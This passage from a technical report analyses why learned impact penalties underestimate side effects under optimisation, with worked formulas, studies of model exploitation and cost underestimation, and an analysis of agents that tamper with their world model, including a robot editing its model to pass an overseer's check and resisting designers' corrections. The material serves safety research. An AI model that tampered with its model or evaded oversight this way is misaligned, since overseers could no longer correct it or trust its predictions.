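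expected prediction gap = λσ²z / √(σ_R² + λ²(τ² + σ²))

Replacing σ² with τ² in the numerator gives the amount by which the chosen plan's real impact falls below average:

expected reduction in real impact = λτ²z / √(σ_R² + λ²(τ² + σ²))

This example uses τ = σ = 2, σ_R = 4 and N = 100, which gives z = 2.508. With λ = 1, the square root is √24, or 4.90, and the gap is 4 × 2.508 / 4.90 = 2.05. With λ = 4, the square root is √144, or 12, and the gap is 16 × 2.508 / 12 = 3.34. The table rounds each entry separately.

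| λ | Predicted impact | Real impact | Prediction gap | Reward above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 5.91 | 7.95 | 2.05 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 3.31 | 6.66 | 3.34 | 3.3 |
| Very large | 2.91 | 6.45 | 3.55 | 0 |

Raising λ from 1 to 4 lowers real impact from 7.95 to 6.66, but it lowers predicted impact by twice as much, so the prediction becomes less reliable as the designer asks for more caution. This matters most if the designer also uses the prediction as a safety check. Suppose a plan may go ahead only if its predicted impact is below 5. The typical plan chosen with λ = 1 fails this check, while the typical plan chosen with λ = 4 passes, even though real impact still averages 6.66.

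The fraction of the predicted reduction that is real is τ²/(τ² + σ²), which is one half in this example. Neither λ nor N affects it. If σ were 4 instead of 2, only a fifth of the reduction would be real. An accurate model matters most when the plans are similar, because τ is then small and most of the difference between their predictions is error.

The same fraction gives the Bayesian correction. If the designer knows the average impact, τ and σ, the corrected prediction is halfway between the original prediction and 10. At λ = 4, this changes 3.31 to 6.66, so the gap disappears. But the correction moves every plan's prediction halfway to 10, so it affects the agent's choice in the same way as halving λ. It makes the safety check accurate on average but doesn't help the agent find a better plan. It can improve the choice only if the designer knows which predictions are less reliable and corrects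 them more strongly.

The assumption that reward and impact are independent is probably too favourable, because ambitious plans often earn more and change more. If their correlation is 0.5, then at λ = 1, V falls from 24 to 16 and the gap rises to 2.51. The chosen plan has a predicted impact of 7.49, but its real impact is 10, the same as that of a randomly picked plan. The penalty has cancelled the agent's preference for high-impact plans, but it has achieved none of the predicted reduction. Shared errors would instead make the gap smaller.

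The formula also assumes that the agent picks the best of N separate plans. An agent that learns by gradual adjustment doesn't choose this way, so N is only a rough measure of how hard it searches. Measurements on trained agents are a better guide to the size of the gap.

### What heavy-tailed errors change

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. A model might have heavy-tailed errors if it is accurate about most plans but occasionally very wrong.

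The table shows the average real impact of plans with a given predicted impact, for three error distributions with the same standard deviation of 2. In this example, half of the plans have a real impact of 8 and half have 12, so the average is 10. The normal distribution has the lightest tails, the Laplace distribution has heavier, exponential tails, and the Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has the heaviest.

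| Predicted impact | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.07 | 8.22 | 8.15 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 8.22 | 8.52 |
| 0 | 8.00 | 8.22 | 8.70 |
| −10 | 8.00 | 8.22 | 9.24 |
| −50 | 8.00 | 8.22 | 9.74 |

With normal errors, a lower prediction is stronger evidence of low impact. A prediction of 2 requires an error of −6 for a plan in the low-impact group and −10 for one in the high-impact group, and the second error is far less likely. With t errors, the evidence gets weaker as predictions become extreme. A prediction of −50 requires an error of −58 or −62, which are almost equally likely. The prediction then shows only that the model made a huge mistake, so the plan's expected real impact is close to average. Errors of −20 or below, ten standard deviations from zero, occur about once in 4,800 predictions with t errors and practically never with normal errors.

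Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They modelled a score as true value plus an independent error and selected only options that scored above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value has much lighter tails, the selected options' expected true value returns to that of an average option as the threshold rises. If the error's tails are light enough and true value has no upper limit, their expected true value instead rises without limit. For an impact penalty, true value corresponds to low impact, so under strong enough selection, heavy-tailed errors can leave the chosen plan with as much real impact as an average one.

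El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the decline can begin early. They studied a goal with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. Stricter selection first improved the goal, then sharply worsened it, and finally returned it to the value it had without selection. Their results suggest that if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% of options (roughly the best of seven plans) can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would need a correlation of 0.99995.

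In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied *best-of-N selection*, in which a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. They ran simulations with up to 512 candidates and six levels of correlation between score and true value. As N grew, the true value of the selected answer kept improving with normal errors and levelled off with Laplace errors. With t-distributed errors that had between 2.5 and six degrees of freedom, it rose and then fell at all six correlations. With 30 degrees of freedom, it did not fall within 512 candidates, although theory predicts that it eventually would.

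Gui and colleagues also showed why ordinary testing can miss the problem. Best-of-N selection depends mainly on the top 1/N of scores. If one plan in 10,000 has a badly understated impact, a test of 100 plans will probably miss it, while an agent that compares 10,000 plans will probably find it. A designer therefore needs to test the penalty with at least as much search as the agent will use.

How fast search finds large errors depends on the tail of the error distribution. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) gives a formula for the Pareto distribution, a power law in which the largest of K draws grows roughly as K^(1/α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 3 and a minimum value of 1, the median largest draw is about 5 for 100 draws and 113 for a million. For a standard normal distribution, the average largest draw is about 2.5 for 100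 draws and 4.9 for a million.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) derives a slower rate of growth for the score in best-of-N selection, only a power of log N, for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones but not power laws. The paper concludes that severe versions of the effect do not arise for this class. This limits how far search can inflate the score, but it does not guarantee a good choice. According to Gui and colleagues, true value eventually returns to average for some of these distributions.

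A penalty that cannot fall below zero is a partial safeguard, because the model cannot understate a plan's impact by more than the impact itself. This minimum would rule out the last two rows of the table above. But the larger a plan's real impact, the more the model can understate it, so errors are unlikely to be independent of real impact.

This dependence can do more harm than heavy tails, even if the errors are normal. Suppose half of the plans are routine, with a real impact of 5 and an error of standard deviation 1. The rest are drastic, with a real impact of 15 and an error of standard deviation 6, because the model has seen few plans like them. A plan with a predicted impact of 4 is about 20 times more likely to be routine than drastic. A plan with a predicted impact of 1 is about 33 times more likely to be drastic. If all rewards are equal and the agent picks the lowest prediction,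 the approximate outcomes are:

| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan is drastic | Average real impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 |
| 10 | 15% | 6.5 |
| 100 | 65% | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 15 |

The penalty would appear to work well in a test with ten plans, but an agent that compared 1,000 plans would almost always choose a drastic one. Gui and colleagues proved the general result for normal errors whose spread depends on true value. As the number of options, N, grows, the true value of the selected option approaches whichever value has the largest error spread. In simulations where the lowest value had the largest spread, the selected option's true value clearly declined as N increased in four of six settings, and in the setting with the largest decline it ended up lower than under random selection. In one failing setting, the score still ranked pairs of options correctly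 83% of the time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an even worse case, in which the expected true value falls without limit although the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal.

How often real predictors have such errors is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score the text that language models write, and found mostly light tails, though one result on random text was ambiguous. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations, the answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. With one of these models, choosing the best of 32 programs instead of a random one reduced the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. The same predictor can thus be safe to optimise on one task and unsafe on another. Because all these predictors score text, the results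 do not show how common the problem is among predictors of impact.

### Noise in AUP's absolute difference

AUP needs a separate calculation because its penalty for each auxiliary goal is the absolute difference between two Q-values. Suppose the action is harmless, so that the true values are equal, but each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two errors has standard deviation √2 × σ. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives:

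average penalty for a harmless action = √(2/π) × √2 × σ = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

Noise therefore adds about 1.13σ per auxiliary goal to the unscaled penalty of a harmless action. It adds less to the penalty of a harmful one, because the two values are already apart and the errors are about as likely to bring them closer together as to separate them further. If the true difference is 2σ, the average penalty is 2.10σ, so noise adds only 0.10σ. The difference between the two actions' average penalties shrinks from 2σ to 0.97σ, which makes the agent less able to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. Noise also makes the agent more timid, because the no-op always has a penalty of exactly zero, since the formula compares it with itself. A designer who sees the agent standing still may respond by lowering λ, which also weakens the penalty for real damage.

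Noise never lowers the average penalty for a fixed action, but it can lower the average penalty for the action the agent picks. In the vase example, stepping past the vase lowered the value of the flower goal by 5. Suppose this is the only auxiliary goal, σ is 2, and the agent compares 100 plans that all do the same damage and have independent errors. The penalty averages 5.09 over all the plans, slightly above the true value. But in some plans the errors will nearly cancel the true difference, and the lowest of the 100 penalties averages about 0.17. A designer who checked the average would conclude that the estimates were slightly too cautious, even though the agent would choose a plan that received almost no penalty for its damage.

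Using more auxiliary goals makes it harder for errors to cancel for every goal, but it also adds noise. With 30 goals, the default in the grid-world experiments, noise alone gives a harmless action an average penalty of about 34σ. An action that changes the value of one goal by 5σ has an average penalty of about 38σ. The penalties of such actions have a standard deviation of nearly 5σ, which is larger than the difference between the two averages. If the errors are independent across goals and plans, the lowest penalty among 100 of these harmful actions is about 26σ, well below that of a typical harmless action. More goals help if the damage affects many of them, because its contribution to the penalty then grows in proportion to the number of goals, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

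Within a single state, every action's penalty uses the same no-op estimate, so the errors are not fully independent and the agent has fewer separate chances to find a low penalty. AUP also introduces a different error when it learns its Q-values, because each update uses the highest value the agent currently expects from the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. The optimizer's curse can therefore inflate the auxiliary Q-values before the agent compares any plans, and a shared overestimate lowers the scaled penalty.

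## Comparing predicted and real costs in trained agents

A designer can let a trained agent choose plans, carry them out somewhere safe, and compare their real impact with what the agent predicted. Error on held-out data, the usual check of a learned model, is a poor substitute because the agent's search favours plans whose impact the model understates.

### A test for model exploitation

The test has four steps:

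1. From each of many starting states, let the agent choose a plan with its usual amount of search, and record the impact it predicts.
2. Carry out the plan in an accurate simulator or a controlled testbed, several times if the outcome varies, and measure the real impact in the same units.
3. Do the same for randomly picked plans from the same starting states.
4. Repeat the test with ten and then a hundred times as many candidate plans.

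| Gap on random plans | Gap on chosen plans | Effect of more search | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | None | No exploitation at this level of search |
| Near zero | Positive | Gap grows | Model exploitation |
| Positive | About the same | None | The model understates impact in general |

Rare damage takes many runs to detect. A robot that breaks the vase on 3% of its trips has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trips without breaking it.

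Wang and colleagues recommend a related test, which they call a paired-candidate protocol and do not claim to have validated. The evaluator fixes a set of candidate plans for one starting state and scores each plan in both the learned model and an independent simulator. One of the results is the selection regret:

selection regret = U(best feasible plan) − U(plan the model selected)

Here U is a plan's score in the independent simulator. In the vase example with λ = 0.5, the short path has a U of 0.71 and the long path 0.90, so a robot that takes the short path has a regret of 0.19. An error causes no regret if the robot still takes the long path. Wang and colleagues also suggest counting how often the model classifies a harmful plan as safe.

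A small fixed set of plans cannot show what a larger search would find, so this protocol can supplement the fourth step above but not replace it. Wang and colleagues point out that even a perfect ranking doesn't help if every candidate is harmful. They also warn that a simulator may leave out the same things as the system it is testing, so the comparison would miss the same damage that the agent misses.

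### Finding the source of the error

Wang and colleagues propose three sensitivity tests that help trace a bad decision to its source:

- *State sensitivity.* The evaluator removes or alters part of the agent's internal state and checks whether the decision changes. If the robot takes the short path whether or not its belief state includes the vase, the penalty is not protecting the vase.
- *Rollout sensitivity.* The evaluator varies how far ahead the model predicts, how uncertain it is and how much error builds up over several steps, then checks how the scores of the candidate plans change. For a vase on a conveyor belt, a ten-step prediction might show no damage while a 20-step prediction shows it falling.
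- *Planner sensitivity.* The evaluator checks whether the search favours plans about which the model is uncertain or several models disagree. Much more disagreement on chosen plans than on random ones suggests exploitation. Little disagreement is weaker evidence of safety, because the models can all be confidently wrong.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish an *underestimated cost* from an *omitted objective*. A cost is underestimated if the penalty covers the hazard but the prediction is too low, as when the robot predicts that the vase will survive. An objective is omitted if the penalty doesn't cover the hazard at all. For example, a robot penalized only for broken vases might scratch the floor. The predicted penalty and the penalty recalculated from what really happened are both zero, so the prediction gap is zero despite the damage.

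An evaluator therefore needs to recalculate the penalty from the real outcome of each completed plan and also measure the damage independently, for example with SafeLife's side-effect score. If the autoencoder in the SafeLife version of AUP does not register green patterns, only the independent score will show that the agent destroyed them.

### An agent trained inside its learned model

An early experiment shows how far predicted results can differ from real ones. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent on a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player. The score was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 over 100 runs counted as solving the task.

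The researchers recorded 10,000 runs of an agent that moved at random. They used these runs to train a model to predict a compressed version of the next frame and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model and tested it in the real game. Because the score measured survival, an inflated score meant that the model understated danger, much as an impact prediction that is too low understates damage.

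In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some runs, stopped the model's monsters from firing at all. It could also move in a way that made a fireball vanish as it began to form. Neither trick worked in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that the controller's access to the model's hidden states made it easier to find ways of manipulating them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode and concludes that an agent trained in a world model "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

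Ha and Schmidhuber tried to limit this by raising the model's *temperature*, a setting that makes its predictions more random. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
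| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent survived in the real game for about as long as a randomly moving agent, which averaged 210. At a temperature of 1.15, it solved the task. More randomness makes it harder for the agent to rely on a trick that needs an exact response from the model. But too much randomness makes the model so difficult that the agent learns less, as the lower real score at 1.30 suggests.

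Exploitation does not explain the whole difference between the agent's scores in the model and in the real game at a temperature of 0.10. The model's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so even a random policy should have scored highly in the model. Ha and Schmidhuber reported the random policy's score only for the real game. Its score in the model would have helped separate exploitation from general error, which is why the test above includes random plans.

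Finding the best temperature also required testing in the real game. Judged by scores in the model alone, 0.10 looks best, and 1.15, which performed best in the real game, looks second worst. A designer who tunes an impact penalty by its predicted impact could make the same mistake.

### Cost estimates that are too low

Safe reinforcement learning offers a closer comparison, because the agent predicts a cost as well as a reward. The designer specifies the cost, for example one unit for each collision, and sets a limit d on the expected total. Many methods then maximise:

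estimated reward − λ × (estimated cost − d)

This resembles the penalised objective for impact, except that λ changes during training. These *primal-dual* methods raise λ when the estimated cost exceeds the limit and lower it when the estimate is below the limit.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn from data collected by earlier versions of their policy. These agents choose actions partly for their low estimated cost, so the optimizer's curse makes the estimates for those actions too low. The error can spread because the agent uses its estimate for one state to learn the estimates for the states that lead to it. Data from older policies make the errors larger, since they may contain little information about what the current policy does.

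Wu and colleagues compared predicted and real costs for the agent's current policy. To measure the real cost, they ran the policy for 100 episodes at points during training and averaged the discounted cost. On both example tasks, a standard off-policy method severely underestimated the cost and did poorly at staying within the limit.

The low estimates also affected λ. Suppose the limit is 25, the real cost is 30 and the estimate is 20. The method then lowers λ when it should raise it, so the agent gives even less weight to a cost it already underestimates. An impact penalty would have the same problem if the designer adjusted λ automatically using predicted impact. Using measured impact for the adjustment would avoid this problem.

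To counter the underestimation, Wu and colleagues trained several cost networks and used the average of their estimates plus k standard deviations. With k = 0, agents broke the limit significantly more often, and on two tasks they never settled on a policy that met it. This supports the view that low estimates caused many of the violations. Larger values of k generally reduced the cost, but very large ones also reduced the reward.

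On one task, however, even the raised estimate did not exceed the real cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the cost being sparse and therefore harder to learn. The same problem could affect impact penalties, because an agent may rarely encounter serious damage.

The problem has persisted. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) lists underestimated cost as a cause of poor safety in off-policy primal-dual methods. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also finds underestimation in methods that handle the cost limit without an adjustable λ, and names it as the main reason agents exceed their cost limits during training.

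### A world model with a cost predictor

Learned cost predictions can nevertheless support very safe behaviour. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trained a world model to predict observations, rewards and costs. A separate network, the *cost critic*, estimated costs beyond the steps the model simulated. In one version, the agent simulates many action sequences, keeps those with a predicted cost below the limit, and picks among them by predicted reward. If too few sequences meet the limit, it ranks all of them by lowest predicted cost, and the optimizer's curse should be strongest in this case.

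Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. On five tasks with only camera images as input, one version of SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as earlier model-based methods such as LAMBDA, and its real cost in the simulator was 94.3% lower. Neither real nor predicted cost should fall below zero, so when the real cost of the plans the agent carried out is near zero, the predicted cost of those plans can be only slightly too low.

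Huang and colleagues found that how far SafeDreamer could reduce costs depended heavily on the size of its model's internal state and on training the model to reconstruct observations. They also attributed the higher costs of Safe SLAC, another method with a learned model, to inaccuracies in that model.

An exact model did not guarantee safety either. One comparison agent planned with the true simulator but struggled on a task with moving obstacles, because it looked only a limited number of steps ahead and had no cost critic. An agent can predict every simulated step correctly and still underestimate a plan's total cost if the damage comes after those steps. Rollout sensitivity is meant to reveal this problem.

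### How far learned models fall short of an oracle

Side effects are often indirect. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that changes a database as the user asked but silently removes a constraint that other services depend on. To study such effects, Madapathi built seven artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables, where a change to one variable spreads to others over time.

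In each test, an agent considered six actions and used a learned model to simulate the next three steps. It rejected any action that it expected to push a safety variable past a threshold, then chose the remaining action with the best predicted result for its goal. If it rejected all six, it did nothing. Madapathi compared the learned models with two reference planners. An *oracle* used the system's true rules, while a "no-model" planner assumed that actions had no effect. The main measure was:

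excess violations = (agent's rate − oracle's rate) / (no-model rate − oracle's rate)

A score of 0 matches the oracle and a score of 1 matches the planner with no model. For example, if the oracle causes violations in 10% of tests and the planner with no model causes them in 30%, a score of 0.25 means violations in 15% of tests.

The best main design had a separate small network for each variable and learned which variables affected which. The table compares it with the best of the less structured models when each action set one variable:

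| System | Best main design | Best less structured model | Same design, given the true connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten variables | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 20 variables | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The difference between the first two models on ten variables was small enough to be noise. It was clearer for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training (0.18 against 0.28). Even a model given the true connections did much worse than the oracle. Madapathi attributes the remaining errors to noise in the observations used to learn the rules and to start each simulation.

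Average prediction error was an imperfect guide to safety. On the ten-variable systems, two of the less structured models had the same average error, 0.011, but excess violations of 0.31 and 0.38. A third had about twice the error, yet its excess violations, at 0.36, fell between those of the other two. Results varied widely between systems, so the exact ranking of the models is uncertain, but the figures support testing a model on the decisions it produces.

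Madapathi also withdrew an earlier version's claim that a similar model caused 36 times fewer violations than a Transformer, a common type of neural network. The earlier model had failed to learn any connections between variables. The test hadn't exposed this, because each action directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable. The unsafe actions also used values outside the range in the training data. When Madapathi moved them inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. Researchers testing predicted side effects should therefore include indirect effects and report results separately for actions inside and outside the training range.

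The study did not test language models. Madapathi notes that some recent agents prompt a language model to simulate the outcomes of actions, and that current models do poorly on formal questions about interventions and counterfactuals. Such questions do not measure how well an agent foresees the side effects of its own actions. To measure this, an evaluator would have to record the agent's predictions before it acts and compare them with the changes it makes to files, databases or other systems.

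### Measuring the gap for an impact penalty

None of these studies measured the gap between predicted and real values for an impact penalty. Ha and Schmidhuber measured survival time, Wu et al. and Huang et al. measured specified safety costs, and Madapathi measured violations of a safety threshold. The tendency to select favourable errors carries over to impact penalties because it does not depend on what the predicted number represents, but the size of the gap may differ.

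Impact could be harder to predict than these costs. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent receives a cost after each action, so it can correct its predictions. Impact also depends on what would have happened under the baseline, which the agent does not observe once it has acted.

With a simulator that can save and restore its state, an evaluator could estimate the real penalty for AUP. For each action the agent chooses, the evaluator would restore the preceding state twice, then take the action in one copy and the no-op in the other. In each copy, the evaluator would run a policy trained for each auxiliary goal, perhaps 100 times, and average the discounted reward for that goal. The absolute difference between the two copies' averages, summed over the goals, gives the estimate before scaling. The evaluator would then subtract the penalty the agent predicted to find the gap.

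The evaluator should train the auxiliary policies as well as possible, because poor ones may fail to reveal a real loss of ability. Random variation between runs also makes absolute differences too large on average, just as noise in the Q-values does. The evaluator should therefore compare two copies that both take the no-op, to see how much of the measured penalty comes from this variation.

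## Checking whether the agent gains by altering its own model

A small prediction gap is little reassurance if the agent can change its model after the test and would gain by doing so. Most of the theory about this danger comes from research on reward tampering.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, a device that an agent's observations pass through before they reach the agent. The device runs a program that changes nothing at first, but the agent can replace it with one that shows the maximum reward of 1 at every step. The box stands for any shortcut that gives an agent control over its own inputs, such as taping a photograph of an intact vase over a camera.

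Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), since the agent might earn the full reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and may also use it at a lower P. This threshold is 0.67 if r is 0.5, and 0.91 if r is 0.9.

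Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent, mostly with informal arguments rather than full proofs. Three of them would use the box: one that maximises reward, one that seeks a goal defined by its observations, and one that tries to predict its observations. The fourth, which seeks knowledge, would not use it constantly, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves to the world to benefit from the box. The reward-maximising agent does not, because it can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact. It loses little by doing so, as would any agent that fakes a number it doesn't need for planning.

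### Computing reward from beliefs

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed computing an agent's utility from its learned model of the environment instead of directly from its observations. If a robot breaks a vase and then tapes a photograph of the intact vase over its camera, its model still represents the vase as broken, so the photograph doesn't increase its utility.

In Hibbard's first example, three hidden on/off variables follow a fixed cycle, except that one of them takes the wrong value 1% of the time. The agent observes two of the variables and earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. If it overwrote its observations, it would miss the random changes and guess less accurately. Its model predicts this, so the agent leaves its observations alone. In the second example, the agent guesses the next value of a variable it observes. It can predict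 three steps out of every four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it expects an average reward of 0.875. Overwriting its observations would lower this to 0.5.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof. An agent that has perfectly learned a deterministic world no longer needs observations, so it loses this reason to avoid deluding itself. The designer must also specify what counts as a vase before the agent has learned its model, and the specification may match nothing in that model. Hibbard's agents earn utility for correct guesses, which directly rewards accurate beliefs, but an impact penalty on predicted damage contains no such reward.

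Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) turned Hibbard's idea into a more general analysis in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their grid worlds, an agent is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area. It sees only four nearby squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each time it steps on a certain square, a fake diamond appears in its view and follows it around, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest reward by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

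A *belief-based reward* is computed from the agent's belief state instead. The agent saw the real diamonds before it corrupted its view, and it can clear the view again by adding a fifth fake. Keeping track of the real diamonds therefore helps a model that is trained to predict future observations, and a suitable reward function could reward the agent for moving the real ones. Everitt and colleagues leave testing this on trained agents to later work.

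An impact penalty computed from the agent's beliefs would also resist the photograph trick, but the agent could then lower the penalty by changing the model that produces those beliefs.

### Which version of the model scores the future

Suppose a robot can complete a task worth 5 only by breaking a vase, which carries a penalty of 10. It could also edit the vase out of its world model, which would take time and energy worth 1.

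| Plan | Score from the present model | Score from the model it will then have |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| Edit the model, then break the vase | 5 − 10 − 1 = −6 | 5 − 0 − 1 = +4 |

If the present model scores the plans, the robot does nothing. If the robot instead counts the penalty that its future model will compute, it edits the model and breaks the vase. It may foresee that the vase will break, but it goes ahead because the edited model won't penalize the breakage.

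Everitt and colleagues check for such incentives with *causal influence diagrams*, which show the agent's decisions, its rewards and other relevant quantities, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a chain makes the incentive possible but doesn't prove that it exists.

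When the future model computes the penalty, the chain runs from the edit to the future model and then to the penalty. Scoring with the present model breaks this chain, because the agent's decision cannot change a model that already exists. Another chain remains, however, because the edit changes the future model, which changes what the robot does later and so what happens to the vase. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that treat this second chain differently. Both score the future with the present model:

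- A *TI-considering* agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) takes into account that its future model will choose its later actions. It predicts that the edited robot would break the vase, so it gives the edit a score of −6.
- A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its present model will choose all its later actions. It expects to leave the vase alone even after the edit, so the edit has a score of −1.

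Neither agent edits its model, but they respond differently if something else is about to change it. Suppose a faulty software update will delete the vase from the model. The TI-considering robot predicts that it would then break the vase, for a score of −5, so it would accept a loss of up to 5 points to stop the update, while the TI-ignoring robot would accept no loss.

According to the paper's Claim 8, a TI-considering agent with belief-based rewards may have an incentive to preserve its model. According to Claim 9, a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its model, provided the designer also makes it assume that its future selves will not use changes in the model as information about the world.

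An incentive to preserve the model is useful if the model is accurate, but harmful if it understates impact. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the vase will survive, and its designers send a correction. The robot expects a reward of 5 without the correction, but with it would refuse the task and get 0. A TI-considering robot would give up as much as 5 in reward to block the correction, whereas a TI-ignoring robot would have no reason to. This favours the TI-ignoring design for impact penalties, since designers will probably need to correct the estimates.

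The disadvantage is that a TI-ignoring agent doesn't protect itself from accidents. It might take a shortcut past a magnet that corrupts its memory, because its plan assumes that it will keep using its present model. *The Veto Variable* (2026), summarizing earlier work on agents that ignore self-modification, describes this kind of risk as arising "via indifference". That earlier work, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. It covered changes to an agent's policy and utility function but assumed that the agent's beliefs stayed the same, so it does not settle what happens when an agent edits its world model.

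### The conditions behind the claims

Everitt and colleagues left side effects to future work, so applying Claims 8 and 9 to impact penalties is an inference. The inference is reasonable because a reward minus a penalty is still a reward, and the agent can compute both from its beliefs. But every prediction in the penalty, including the baseline, must come from the present model. Otherwise the robot could edit its model to predict that the vase was about to fall anyway, and the edit would again be worth +4.

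Both claims also require a fixed reward function, including a fixed penalty weight λ. If the designer adjusted λ automatically, as primal-dual methods do, an agent could lower λ by editing its model to predict less impact. To rule this out, the agent would have to score its plans with the current λ as well as the current model.

The model must also be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if an overseer reads the model's predictions before approving a plan. Suppose the task is now worth 15, so breaking the vase has a net value of 5 even with an accurate penalty. The overseer rejects any plan with a predicted penalty above 5. If the robot leaves its model alone, the overseer rejects the plan and the robot gets 0. If it first edits the vase out of the model, the overseer approves the plan, which scores 15 − 10 − 1 = 4 under the present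 model. The robot therefore gains by tampering even though its present model counts the damage in full. The overseer could prevent this by using a copy of the model that the robot cannot change.

Even when these conditions hold, the reward function must *interpret belief states correctly*. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the penalty is 10 times the second number, which originally meant the probability that the vase is broken. If the vase is 90% likely to be broken, the penalty should be 9. If retraining swaps the two numbers, the penalty falls to 1 although the robot's belief hasn't changed. This can happen without tampering, so a designer should check the penalty on known cases after every update to the model.

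An agent could also look for belief states that the reward function scores incorrectly. Claim 9 rules out an incentive to change the model, but the agent may still gain by exploiting a mistake in how the penalty uses it.

### Is the incentive stronger than for reward tampering?

Naiff and Goel say that an agent has more reason to tamper with its world model than with its reward. Whether this is true depends on how the agent scores its plans.

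The agent gains nothing from either kind of tampering if its present model and reward function score everything. If it instead counts whatever its future model and reward function will produce, it can gain from both, and may gain more from reward tampering. For example, deleting the vase from its model saves the robot at most the penalty of 10, but rewriting its reward function to give 5 at every step would yield 50 over ten steps, even if the robot never did the task.

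Naiff and Goel's view fits a mixed design, in which the task reward depends on what really happens but the penalty comes from the agent's future model. Such a design is plausible because an outside observer can often easily check whether a box has arrived, while measuring impact requires a prediction. In the vase example, tampering with the model is then worth +4 to the agent. The agent can't fake the task reward, because the box still has to arrive.

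However, a corrupted model makes the agent's other plans worse. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, an undated note on Hibbard's proposal, points out that an inaccurate model leads to much simpler failures than self-delusion, such as a person mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and trying to dry their hair with it. If a robot without vases in its model drives over the shards, gets a puncture and loses L in task reward, its net gain from the edit is only 4 − L, which is negative when L is 5.

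This protection is weakest for beliefs about side effects, where it matters most for an impact penalty, because an agent can often do its task without those beliefs being accurate. A selective edit would interfere with the task even less. For example, the robot could keep predicting sharp fragments on the floor and steer around them, while its model no longer classified them as a broken vase. L would then be close to zero.

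If the penalty has its own model, which the robot uses for nothing else, altering that model doesn't harm the robot's planning at all. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about observations. An agent that shares observations with its reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs the information. Giving each its own observations removes this reason and strengthens the incentive to tamper. A separate model therefore doesn't protect the penalty if the agent can change that model and benefits from doing so.

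### Checking which version does the scoring

A designer can start by checking the planning code. Everitt and colleagues' pseudo-code for a TI-ignoring agent with belief-based rewards takes the current model, belief state and reward function as inputs. The agent predicts its future belief states with the current model and scores them with the current reward function. The designer can test whether a planner does this by adding an edit action to a simulated environment and having the planner score the plan that edits the model and breaks the vase. A score of +4 instead of −6 means that the planner is using the future model to compute the penalty.

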